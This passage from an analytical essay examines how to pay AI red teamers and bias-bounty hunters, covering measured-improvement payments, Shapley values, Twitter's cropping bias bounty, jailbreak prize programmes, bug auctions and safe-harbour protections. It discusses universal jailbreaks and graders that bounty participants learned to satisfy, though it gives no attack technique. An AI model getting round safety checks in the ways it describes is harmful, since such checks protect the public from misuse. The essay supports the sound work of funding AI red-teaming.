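Abernethy and Frongillo (2011) proposed an earlier version of this idea for machine learning contests in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*. They criticised the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in film recommendations. An improvement of 9.9% would have earned nothing, and one of 20% would have earned no more than one of 10%. In their mechanism, anyone can change a shared model, and each person's profit equals how much their change improves the model on test data, which the organiser reveals at the end. Participants leave a deposit and lose money if their change makes the model worse. Abernethy and Frongillo borrowed this payment rule from prediction markets, where a trader's profit can depend on how far she improves on the previous trader's forecast. The system of Globus-Harris and colleagues needs no deposit because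 it tests each change before accepting it.

That test can still make mistakes. If enough people submit fixes, some will do well on the held-out data by luck, and hunters can learn from which ones pass. Globus-Harris and colleagues calculate how much data a developer needs to guard against this. Let ε be the smallest drop in overall error that the system must never reject, *U* the number of submissions and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With at least

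65 × ln(2*U*/δ) / ε³

held-out cases, the system rejects no fix worth ε or more and accepts none worth less than half of ε. For 1,000 submissions, a 5% risk and an ε of one percentage point, this comes to about 690 million cases. A thousand times as many submissions would require only 65% more data, but halving ε would require eight times as much.

The formula covers the worst case, and Globus-Harris and colleagues say that more elaborate methods would need less held-out data, a tenth as much in this example. But the largest held-out set in their census tests had only about 39,000 cases. A developer with that much data has to either accept some risk of paying for apparent improvements that are due to chance, or pay only for large improvements.

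### Splitting a fix, and arriving second

A hunter gains nothing by dividing her work into smaller submissions. Suppose the hunter who earned $15,000 splits her group into two halves, each with 5% of all cases, and her fix lowers the error rate by 20 points in one half and 10 in the other. She earns $10,000 for the first and $5,000 for the second, the same total as before. If the developer accepts only fixes that lower the overall error rate by at least 0.75 points, the second half earns nothing, so she loses $5,000 by splitting. The rule therefore doesn't reward the mass-produced small reports that the $50 tier attracted at DEF CON.

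The order in which hunters submit does affect what they earn. Suppose hunter A has the $15,000 fix, and hunter B has a fix for the same group that achieves two-thirds of the same gain and nothing else:

| | Hunter A | Hunter B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A submits first | $15,000 | $0 |
| B submits first | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Average of both orders | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The developer pays $15,000 and ends up with the same error rate either way. But if B is quicker, he earns twice as much as A for a worse fix. A hunter with a partial fix should therefore submit it immediately, and one with a good fix takes a risk by improving it further.

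The last row of the table is the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's earnings from game theory. As *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) describes it, one imagines the team's members joining in every possible order, notes how much each adds on joining, and takes the average. With *n* members, member *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

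where the sum runs over every set *S* of other members, |*S*| is the number of people in it and *v*(*S*) is what they achieve together. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these four conditions: the payments add up to the total value, members who always contribute equally receive equal amounts, a member who never adds anything receives nothing, and each member's payment for two combined projects is the sum of their payments for each project. Because of the first condition, the developer's ceiling still holds.

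Payment in proportion to measured improvement is harder to use than payment in order of arrival. Red teamers can't know their final payment until the bounty closes, because a later fix may overlap with theirs. The number of combinations to test also doubles with each fix, so 20 fixes give more than a million.

Paying by Shapley value also rewards people who use false names. If two hunters submit identical $15,000 fixes, each receives $7,500. If one of them submits a second copy from another account, each of the three copies earns $5,000, so she collects $10,000. If the developer instead pays in order of arrival, the extra copy earns nothing.

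A simpler way to reduce the unfairness is to publish the updated model after each accepted fix. A hunter can then check whether the problem she is working on still exists, which researchers in OpenAI's security bounty can't do because reports stay secret.

### Census data and two classes of students

Globus-Harris and colleagues first tried the system on US census data, without human hunters. They started with a deliberately crude model and submitted fixes for 11 groups defined by race, sex or age. Once the system had accepted a fix for a group, that group's error rate did not rise again, but fixes for other groups could raise it before then. In a test on incomes in Oregon, the fixes for young and middle-aged people raised the error rate for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, whose own fix came later.

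On employment data from New York, they submitted the same groups in two orders. The system accepted the fixes for men and for women in one order and rejected both in the other, but the final overall error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points. If a different hunter had submitted each fix, the order would have determined who earned money while hardly affecting the developer's result. The order mattered more for Black people in the data, for whom the final error rates differed by 6.5 percentage points.

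In 2022, 83 students in 36 teams tried the method in a class at the University of Pennsylvania. Each team improved its own copy of a model, so teams didn't compete for the same errors. The trial also left out the protection against lucky passes. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention no payments, but they list the 15 accepted fixes of one of the most successful teams, which lowered its model's error rate from 27.96% to 16.68%. At $1 million for the whole error, five of those fixes would have earned roughly these amounts:

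| Group | Share of cases (μ) | Improvement (Δ) | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 52.4% | 11.3 points | $59,300 |
| Women | 47.6% | 10.6 points | $50,500 |
| People over 62 | 11.9% | 0.3 points | $370 |
| People over 30 working unpaid in a family business | 0.2% | 8.1 points | $170 |
| Cases chosen by a program trained on the model's errors | 0.1% | 24.0 points | $220 |

The first two fixes account for 97% of the team's total improvement. They covered men and women, who together make up all the cases, so the students had in effect replaced a weak starting model. The other 13 fixes would have earned about $3,000 in total, though several probably took more work than the first two. The fix that helped its own group most would have earned only $220. A developer that doesn't want to spend most of its budget on obvious improvements should make them itself before it opens the bounty.

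The most successful teams combined their own judgement with automated search, and did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone. This is some evidence that a developer gains from inviting people instead of only running a search program.

*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial in 2023, in which 139 students competed in teams for about a month to improve one shared model that predicted people's incomes. Teams earned points, not money, in proportion to how far each accepted fix lowered the error. They submitted 6,914 pairs, and the system accepted 20, from 11 teams. One team made the first seven accepted updates, and later teams had much smaller errors left to correct. The combined model was only about 0.01% better than the best single team's model.

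Another team automated its search and submitted 3,137 pairs, almost half the total. No one had to read them, unlike the reports that overwhelmed curl's maintainers, but testing them took so much computing time that other teams' submissions got stuck in a queue. Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend limiting the number of submissions per team, which would also make it harder to succeed by trial and error.

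They also suggest paying more for the same improvement as the contest goes on, so that people keep working after the easy fixes are gone. This would weaken two useful features of the original rule. The most the developer could have to pay would rise to the starting error times the highest price it offers, and a hunter with a good fix would have a reason to withhold it until the price rose. OpenAI created a similar incentive when it doubled its prize for a universal jailbreak.

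### Twitter's human judges

Twitter had run a bias bounty a year before the framework appeared. According to Twitter (2021), the contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021 and concerned the model that decided how to crop pictures in users' feeds. Twitter gave entrants the model and its code, and named four people to judge the entries.

According to Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, entries received points for the type of harm they demonstrated, with more for stereotyping or denigrating people than for damaging their reputation or finances. Multipliers then raised the score if the harm was severe, affected many users or was likely to occur, and if the entrant had supported the claim well. First prize was $3,500, second $1,000 and third $500, with two further prizes of $1,000 for the most innovative and most generalisable entries.

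Human judges rewarded several entries that would have earned nothing under the formula. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the first-placed entry showed the model preferred slim, young, feminine and light-skinned faces. Another winner found that it favoured emojis with lighter skin. No test data include a right answer for which of two faces a crop should keep, so nobody could have calculated an error rate for either finding. A third winner showed that a border around a picture prevents the model from cropping it, a finding that doesn't concern any group of people.

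Twitter calls the scoring rubric the hardest part of the contest, because it had to be specific enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms that nobody had foreseen. Twitter didn't publish the winners' scores, so outsiders can't check how the judges applied the rubric. Several entries found similar harms. The second-place entry confirmed the age bias that the winner had found and added an analysis of group photographs that included people with disabilities. If Twitter had paid by marginal contribution, that entry would have earned money only for what it added.

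AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* criticised the prizes as small, at an average of $1,400 per winner. About 25 other participants earned nothing.

The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, raised a more fundamental objection. Kucenko and colleagues report that it argued that giving more points for harms to many people discourages anyone from looking for biases against small groups, such as transgender people. The formula has the same effect. At the price used above, a fix that eliminates a 40% error rate for 0.5% of cases earns $2,000, while a 15-percentage-point improvement for 10% of cases earns $15,000. A developer could set a higher price for groups it thinks it has neglected, but someone would again have to judge which groups deserve it.

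### Language models

None of the five bias bounties that Kucenko and colleagues found in a search up to November 2024 paid in proportion to measured improvement. Three involved language models. Bugcrowd runs private contests for its customers, in which more severe biases earn higher payments. The US Defense Department offered $24,000 for evidence of bias in an open-source model, with $9,000 for first place. One contest run by the non-profit Humane Intelligence came closer to the framework. Participants built programs to predict which prompts would make a model misbehave, which is something like supplying *g* without *h*, because the programs didn't repair the failures they predicted. Humane Intelligence scored the programs on held-out data but paid a fixed $1,500 to the winner in each category.

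The Shapley value has since spread to language models, though as a way of crediting data, documents and other models instead of red teamers:

- *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) divides revenue among the documents that a model summarises, and uses an approximation because the exact calculation is impractical on a large scale.
- *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) values nine sources of training data by evaluating all 512 combinations of them.
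- *Compositional RL* (2026) uses it to credit language models that work on a problem together.

A developer could adapt the second of these and treat each red teamer's attacks as a source of training data. It would train its model with and without her attacks, test both versions against new attacks, and pay her in proportion to the improvement. These payments might be very different from payments based on the number of breaks. In the retraining experiment that Help Net Security described, the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence, so it would have earned less.

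The payment would then also depend on how well the developer used the attacks. In the original framework, the hunter submits the fix, so the test measures her own work. A red teamer can't retrain a model that she can reach only through a website, and if the developer trains badly on an excellent finding, she loses the money. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a prediction market that doesn't require a fix. It also rewards participants for the evidence they submit, while limiting how much the platform can lose. But it needs a numerical measure of the evidence's quality, and developers haven't agreed on one for jailbreaks.

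A chatbot's error rate is also hard to define. Anthropic's reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, and participants in its first bounty learned to satisfy the automated grader. If payment depends on such a grader, a hunter can earn money by submitting a fix that changes the grades without making the model safer.

The most serious difficulty is that μ and Δ describe a fixed population of cases. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct bias that arises because the data leave people out or lack the information needed to predict well for them. The population in a census changes slowly, but people who attack a chatbot choose their inputs to get around whatever the developer last fixed. An attack that was absent from last month's conversations may be common next month because someone has posted it online.

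The formula can badly underpay for fixes to rare, catastrophic misuse. Suppose that one conversation in ten million uses a technique that gets instructions for a biological weapon, and a red teamer supplies a fix that stops it every time. Then μ is 0.0000001 and Δ is 1, so with *c* set at $1 million for the whole error, she earns ten cents. To match Anthropic's $35,000 prize, the developer would have to set *c* at $350 billion, and a ceiling based on that price would no longer protect its budget. Weighting each error by the harm it could do would raise her payment, but the developer would have to estimate that harm. The developer would also need a way to detect the improvement, because a held-out set of 39,000 conversations would almost certainly contain no examples of the technique.

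## How the payment rules compare, and what a finding is worth

The seven cases pay for different things and leave different people with the risk of an unsuccessful search:

| Case | What earns money | Who judges | Who bears the risk of finding nothing | Main distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software bounties | The first valid report of a bug, priced by severity | The company that pays | The searcher | Guesses are cheap to send, and second place earns nothing |
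| Hourly contracts | Time | The client, when it renews or ends the contract | The developer | Easy work pays as well as difficult work |
| Universal jailbreak prizes | Answers to a fixed list of forbidden questions | The developer | The searcher | Flaws outside the list earn nothing |
| Price lists for AI flaws | A listed type of flaw, priced by harm | The developer, or 0DIN as an outside buyer | The searcher | Rare failures and flaws without a known fix earn little |
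| Shared prize pools | Rank and number of breaks | AI judges and programs, with some appeals to a government institute | The searcher, though the sponsor pays the full pool anyway | People repeat one weakness many times |
| OLMo bounty at DEF CON | Evidence that the model card is wrong | A panel from the developer and its partner, with appeals to outside experts | The searcher | The $50 tier attracted single jailbreaks |
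| Measured improvement | A fall in the error rate on held-out data | A program | The searcher | Fixes for rare, catastrophic misuse earn almost nothing |

The same discovery could therefore earn very different sums. Someone who spent 50 hours finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons would earn $5,000 at $100 an hour. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for such a jailbreak and OpenAI $50,000, while 0DIN's terms allow $5,000 for a jailbreak of high severity. The top bounty for a report at DEF CON was $500. The fix for such a jailbreak was worth ten cents under the measured-improvement formula, in the example that priced a model's whole error at $1 million.

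These sums can't all reflect what the finding is worth, and a sensible price doesn't have to equal that value. A developer should pay no more than the finding is worth to it, and the least a searcher will accept depends on her costs. If she could earn $100 an hour elsewhere and has a 25% chance of success in 50 hours, she needs a reward of at least $20,000. A developer that values the finding at $150,000 can offer anything between $20,000 and $150,000, but one that values it at $10,000 shouldn't try to buy the search.

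### Harm avoided

The most direct way to value a finding is to multiply how much fixing it lowers the chance of misuse by the loss that misuse would cause. Suppose a fix lowers the chance of a serious misuse in the coming year from 2% to 0.5%. The finding is then worth 1.5% of the loss, which is $150,000 for a $10 million loss and $150 million for a $10 billion loss.

The price depends mostly on the guess about the loss. Errors in the probabilities also change it, but usually by less. For example, if the chance before the fix was really 0.7%, the finding is worth $20,000 instead of $150,000. But two reasonable people could disagree by a factor of a thousand about the damage from a biological attack, and there have been too few attacks to settle the question.

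The method works much better for small, frequent harms. If an assistant leaks 2,000 customers' e-mails a year and each leak costs $100 in compensation and staff time, a fix that ends the leaks saves $200,000 a year. The company can check both numbers. It should also subtract the cost of the fix, including losses from any legitimate requests that a new filter blocks.

### The cost of finding the flaw another way

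A developer could hire someone else to look for a flaw instead of buying the finding from the person who offers it. If a 40-hour search at $100 an hour has a 20% chance of finding the same flaw, the developer should expect to pay for five searches, or $20,000.

The flaw stays open while the searches run. If they take six weeks and the flaw causes $150,000 a year in expected harm, the delay adds about $17,000 to the $20,000 price of the searches, so an immediate report is worth about $37,000. If the expected harm is $150 million a year, the same delay costs about $17 million, and the price of the searches hardly matters. Replacement cost is therefore most useful for ordinary flaws, where it limits the price of a report without much argument about harm.

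It also explains why automated tools should lower some prices. If a developer's own model would have found a flaw next week for $50 of computing, an outside report is worth little more than $50 plus the harm the flaw would have caused in that week. This holds only if the developer really would have run the search. A flaw may look easy to find once a triager has read the report, and the triager may be tempted to say that staff would soon have found it. The method also doesn't suit a flaw that nobody anticipated, because a developer can only price a search if it knows what to search for.

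### What rival buyers would pay

A rival's offer seems to be better evidence of value than an estimate, because somebody is prepared to pay it. Charlie Miller, a security researcher who had worked for the US National Security Agency, collected such prices for software exploits (working attacks). *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) reports prices ranging from $500, which Mozilla paid for bugs in its own products, up to $200,000–$250,000, which a government official said some people paid. Miller thought a fair price for a flaw in Internet Explorer could be anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000.

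The market for vulnerabilities later grew. Schneier argued in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* that this harmed everyone, because finding vulnerabilities had improved security as long as finders mainly wanted recognition, which gave them a reason to disclose what they found. Cluley (2012) reports in *Google and Microsoft can't outbid the US govt* researcher Christopher Soghoian's argument that software companies would always lose a bidding war with the US government.

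These buyers paid for what they could do with an exploit, which may have little to do with the harm it does to others. A criminal who expects to steal $50,000 won't bid more than that, even if the theft causes $2 million of damage. A terrorist may have little money but intend enormous harm. Rival bids are therefore a poor measure of value, though they may help a developer set a price. The developer may not have to match them, because selling to criminals carries legal risks and many researchers would refuse to do it at any price.

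Outbidding attackers may not be the best use of the money either. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which models the market for unpatched vulnerabilities, found that price alone doesn't control the market. Paying for tools that help people discover vulnerabilities was a more efficient way to deplete attackers' stock of them. HackerOne sells bounty services, so it had no obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

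### What the finding adds

The calculations so far treat each finding on its own, but its marginal contribution depends on which other flaws are still open. Imagine a model with three universal jailbreaks, any one of which gives an attacker all the help he needs. He has a 50% chance of discovering each of them this year, independently of the others, and would cause a loss of $1 million:

| Jailbreaks still open | Chance that he discovers at least one | Value of closing one more |
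| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 87.5% | $125,000 |
| 2 | 75% | $250,000 |
| 1 | 50% | $500,000 |
| 0 | 0% | – |

If the developer paid by marginal contribution in order of arrival, the last person to report would earn four times as much as the first for an equally dangerous jailbreak, which would encourage people to hold their findings back. In the students' census models the early fixes earned most of the money, but here they earn less because an attacker who loses one route can use another. The Shapley value would give each finder about $292,000, but the developer would have to wait for all three reports, and it never knows how many jailbreaks remain.

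The order matters much less if attackers are unlikely to succeed. If they have a 1% chance of finding each jailbreak, closing any of the three is worth roughly $10,000, regardless of the order. Marginal contribution is therefore hardest to use for weak safeguards, which have many jailbreaks that attackers can easily find.

### Price as a measure of security

Prices can also show how secure a system is. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring this by the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability. To estimate it, a company would offer a reward for each new vulnerability, fix every one people report and wait for the reports to stop. If a $20,000 reward then goes unclaimed, the cost to break is presumably at least $20,000, since anyone who could find a vulnerability for less would profit by reporting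 it. The encryption company RSA had already offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys its system used.

A thief also compares cost with gain. In Schechter's example, a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, provided he can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

A company can also test a competitor's product by offering to buy a vulnerability in it. If a tester sells one for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so breaking the product costs at most $5,000. Whenever 0DIN buys an ordinary language model jailbreak for $1,000, the purchase likewise shows that somebody was willing to break that model for $1,000 or less.

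The upper limit works reasonably well for AI models, but the lower one doesn't. Schechter's reasoning requires the developer to have fixed every vulnerability it knows about. Developers can often only reduce how frequently a jailbreak works, and an attacker who has read about an unfixed one spends nothing to discover it. The reward must also be open to whoever could find a flaw most cheaply, but Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their biology prizes to people they have vetted.

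An attacker can also reuse a jailbreak. If it cost $35,000 to develop and he uses it in 10,000 frauds, that comes to $3.50 per fraud. Someone who wants to kill people isn't comparing the reward with his profit, so the developer can't conclude from any price that it is safe from him.

The measure also goes out of date quickly. If a new attack tool halves the hours a search takes, a model that cost $60,000 to break in spring costs $30,000 by autumn, even if the developer hasn't changed it. Comparisons are more reliable. If the same people attack two versions of a safeguard in the same month for the same reward, the difference in cost is probably due to the safeguards.

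### Bounties as auctions

Schechter also suggested raising the reward over time, so that the company doesn't overpay for easy findings. Ozment's *Bug Auctions* (2004) analysed this as an auction with one buyer and many sellers. The reward starts low and rises until somebody reports a bug, then returns to its starting level. In Ozment's example, it starts at $100 and rises by a dollar an hour, reaching $436 after two weeks without a report.

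The developer doesn't have to estimate how hard each bug is to find, because testers will wait until the reward covers their costs. It can also forecast the bill. If the reward starts at *R*₀ and rises by *r* a day for *t* days, and testers report *v* bugs, the total is at most

*rt* + *vR*₀.

If the reward starts at $5,000 and rises by $100 a day, the developer pays at most $136,500 for 20 bugs found over a year.

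A tester who has found a bug may wait for a higher reward, at the risk that someone else reports it first. Suppose the reward rises by *r* a day and the daily risk is *h*. When the reward is *R*, waiting another day gains her *r* and loses her *hR* on average, so she should report when *R* reaches *r*/*h*. If the reward rises by $100 a day, she waits until it reaches $10,000 at a 1% daily risk, or $100,000 at a 0.1% risk.

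The developer therefore pays most for the bugs that other people are least likely to find. If Atefi and colleagues are right about rediscovery, these bugs are often the least urgent to fix, because criminals are unlikely to find them either. An auction can reveal the price a tester will accept for a bug without revealing what the bug is worth.

The auction also depends on testers fearing that someone else will find the same bug. Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004) challenged the view that searching for vulnerabilities benefits society, and Ozment explains that its argument assumes vulnerabilities are scattered at random. If they are, two people would rarely find the same one, so a tester could wait almost indefinitely before reporting it. In Gray Swan's contests to break AI models, dozens of people often made the same break, but most of the widely effective attack families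 each came from one person, so the testers who find the best attacks may risk the least by waiting.

Frequent model updates make waiting riskier, since an update may block a jailbreak before its finder sells it. Resetting the reward also makes it less profitable to report one jailbreak in several wordings, because only the first report earns the high price. But the developer still pays the starting reward for each version it accepts. The budget formula does little to protect the developer if nobody can tell whether two reports describe the same jailbreak.

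Ozment also worries that testers will agree to withhold reports until the reward has risen. He proposes keeping the number of testers secret, so that no group can be sure it controls the supply of reports. This secrecy conflicts with the case for publishing participation figures, which outsiders need to interpret an unclaimed prize.

A tester who reports a bug for a reward can still sell it to criminals before it is fixed. Ozment suggests withholding part of the reward if attackers use the bug during that time. This makes resale less attractive, but it also penalises an honest tester if somebody else discovers the bug independently.

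### Selling information the buyer has not seen

A red teamer usually has to reveal her finding before the developer sets a price. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the underlying problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), where he pointed out that a buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying.

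Arrow suggested that a buyer might instead go by the average value of similar information in the past. Price lists for flaws work much like this. If half the findings in a category are worth $2,000 and half are worth $20,000, the average is $11,000. A developer that offers $11,000 for any finding in the category overpays for the weak ones, and anyone with a strong one has a reason to look for another buyer. The findings it receives may then be worth less than $11,000 on average. Letting triagers adjust the reward after reading the report solves this problem, but the seller must then trust them, which was the original problem.

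Miller described offering a US government organisation an attack on a common Linux program in 2006. They agreed on $80,000 if it also worked on a particular version of Linux, and he handed it over for testing. More than two weeks later the buyer was still undecided, and Miller, getting nervous, renegotiated to $50,000 with no conditions. While he waited, he had published a hash of the attack, a short code that proves someone held a file on a certain date without revealing its contents. A hash can help establish who found something first, but it doesn't oblige a buyer to pay for it.

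His second attempt failed. In January 2007 an acquaintance found a vulnerability in Microsoft PowerPoint, and Miller helped him look for a buyer. Offers started at $5,000. The two men settled on $12,000, then learned that Microsoft had already patched the vulnerability, 24 days after its discovery.

Miller suggested a way to demonstrate a software attack without revealing how it works. The buyer installs a fresh copy of the program on the seller's hardware, watches the attack succeed and leaves without the hardware. This wouldn't work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can record everything the red teamer types. Her demonstration, and even her search, may reveal the finding before she decides to sell it. This problem doesn't arise with open-weight models, which she can run herself.

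Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that a buyer can know in advance whether information would be relevant. The buyer is then unsure whether the seller can obtain it and will disclose it reliably. The prizes for universal jailbreaks fit this description, because the developer can name a price in advance and vet applicants for ability. 0DIN quotes a rough price based on a short abstract, which helps with less predictable findings. But Miller warns that even a vague description may help a skilled buyer find the flaw himself.

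### Why a developer might underpay

Once a developer has the report, it can fix the flaw whether or not it pays. According to Ozment, a company could cheat by falsely calling a report a duplicate, understating the flaw's severity, or planting bugs and having an accomplice report them so that a high reward returns to its starting level. He expects concern for its reputation to prevent most of this.

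Reputation is a weaker safeguard if nobody can see the cheating, and a researcher can't tell a deliberate downgrade from an honest mistake. A company that pays 400 rewards a year, averaging $600, would save $12,000 by unfairly halving one in ten. That is a bad trade if even one researcher takes a serious finding elsewhere, but a manager with a fixed budget may care more about the saving.

An honest developer may also underpay, because it bears only part of the harm its model causes. Suppose lawsuits and lost customers would cost it 2% of the loss from a misuse, and the victims would bear the rest. A finding that avoids $150,000 of expected harm is then worth only $3,000 to the developer, so it wouldn't offer the $20,000 needed to attract the red teamer with a 25% chance of success, even though the search would be well worth the money to society.

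The publicity can hurt the developer. Ozment notes that customers may judge security by the number of patches, so a company that pays people to find flaws and then fixes them can look less secure than one that doesn't search. Public embarrassment may push some companies to do better, but Rescorla found no good data showing that it leads software vendors to make more secure products.

### Rubrics, appeals and independent judges

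A published rubric makes payments easier to predict and dispute, but also easier to earn with useless answers, as in Anthropic's first bounty. For biological weapons, publishing a detailed rubric would reveal what a dangerous answer contains. Anthropic could still publish the price of each partial result and keep the grading criteria private.

Appeals correct individual mistakes, but they are too expensive for small rewards. A review that takes six hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $600, more than twice OpenAI's $250 minimum reward. An appeal makes more sense when the developer has downgraded a finding from $5,000 to $1,000. If the red teamer pays a $600 fee that she gets back when she wins, appealing is worthwhile whenever she has at least a 13% chance of recovering the $4,000 difference. The fee discourages hopeless appeals, but also good ones from people who can't spare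 $600.

Ozment, following Schechter, prefers to have a trusted third party, rather than the company, verify each report, grade its severity and pay the reward from money the company deposited in advance. Testers could remain anonymous. The third party would know less about the product than the company does, so every report would need a working demonstration. That is reasonable to require for a software bug, but a demonstration is harder to produce for a model's gradual drift into unsafe medical advice.

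Ozment would return any unclaimed money to the company, so the company would still save money by rejecting a report. If that money went into the next year's bounty instead, the company would gain nothing by rejecting a good report. But it would have to set aside the full budget even in a year when its product had few flaws.

Somebody also has to choose and pay the judge. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warn of a conflict of interest when companies select their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues (2020) are more hopeful about third-party auditors. They point to financial accounting, where companies prefer credible auditors, and suggest that auditors could have secure access to confidential information. They also consider licensing AI auditors but doubt whether one licence could cover such varied systems. A government institute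 like UK AISI doesn't depend on developers' fees, though it may need their cooperation to access models.

### Outside money

An independent judge can enforce the price a developer promised, but can't raise it if it's too low. An outside funder could make up the shortfall. In the example above, the developer would pay $3,000 and the funder $17,000, and the public would avoid $150,000 of expected harm.

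The developer might then offer nothing and let the funder pay the full $20,000. The funder could require the developer to contribute a minimum share, but the funder would have to know what the finding was worth to the developer. The funder also can't make the developer fix the flaw, so a red teamer might be paid in full for a dangerous jailbreak that still works.

Brundage and colleagues say that the audited companies, large companies across the industry or taxpayers could pay for audits. They also discuss a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the level of safety it wants and private organisations compete to design and carry out the oversight. Such an organisation could run a bounty with money the developer doesn't control, but it too might become lenient if developers could choose between overseers.

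Shared funding makes particular sense for a flaw that affects many models. If five developers would each gain $4,000 from learning about it, that knowledge is worth $20,000 to them together, but each might hope another will buy it and share it. A common fund could pay the $20,000 once and inform all five. Arrow's analysis supports this arrangement. Copying information costs very little, so everyone who can use it well should have it for free, but somebody has to reward the person who produced it.

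FLARE-AI could provide the reporting channel for such a fund, though it doesn't pay for reports itself. Longpre and colleagues designed it so that people can send one form to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. They acknowledge that collecting information about flaws in one place can create a target for attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports. But sending a report to more recipients still gives more people a chance to leak a jailbreak before every developer has fixed it.

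Brundage and colleagues also suggest that developers could share a team of red teamers, which would give smaller companies access to people they couldn't afford alone. They warn that such a team might become too uniform in its methods and give its members false confidence.

### Safe harbour

Some red teamers have no contract or invitation, and their testing can break the developer's terms of service. The developer may then close their accounts, and that risk is part of the cost of searching. If a researcher has a 5% chance of losing access that is worth $20,000 to her other work, her expected loss is $1,000, or ten hours' pay at $100 an hour.

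Longpre and colleagues say in the 2024 paper that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or an opportunity to appeal. They believe this pushes researchers towards milder tests, such as looking for harmless misbehaviour in text instead of more disturbing results in images. A higher bounty would only partly correct this, since the researcher most afraid of losing her account may be the one who depends on it most. Their evidence for these effects comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

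They ask developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they follow the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect these researchers' accounts from moderation and suspension. The technical safe harbour is especially important for AI because people usually need an account to use a leading model, but can test a search engine without one.

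Criminals could pose as researchers to get protected access. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or non-profits decide who receives it. This takes the choice away from the developer, which might favour people who share its views or know its staff. But the universities would need time and money to vet applicants, and an independent hacker might find it as hard to win approval from a university as from a company. Alternatively, developers could keep suspending suspicious accounts but offer a transparent appeal. That would be easier to run and open to everyone, but a researcher could lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision.

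Both arrangements would bind only the developer. Under US Justice Department guidelines from 2022, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but the guidelines define that research in terms of security flaws. Longpre and colleagues extend the idea to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, but prosecutors have not promised to do the same. Some evidence, such as child sexual abuse material generated by a model, is also illegal to possess whatever the researcher's purpose. A developer can't authorise a researcher to collect it, and the FLARE-AI survey found that few reporting systems tell people what to do if they come across it.
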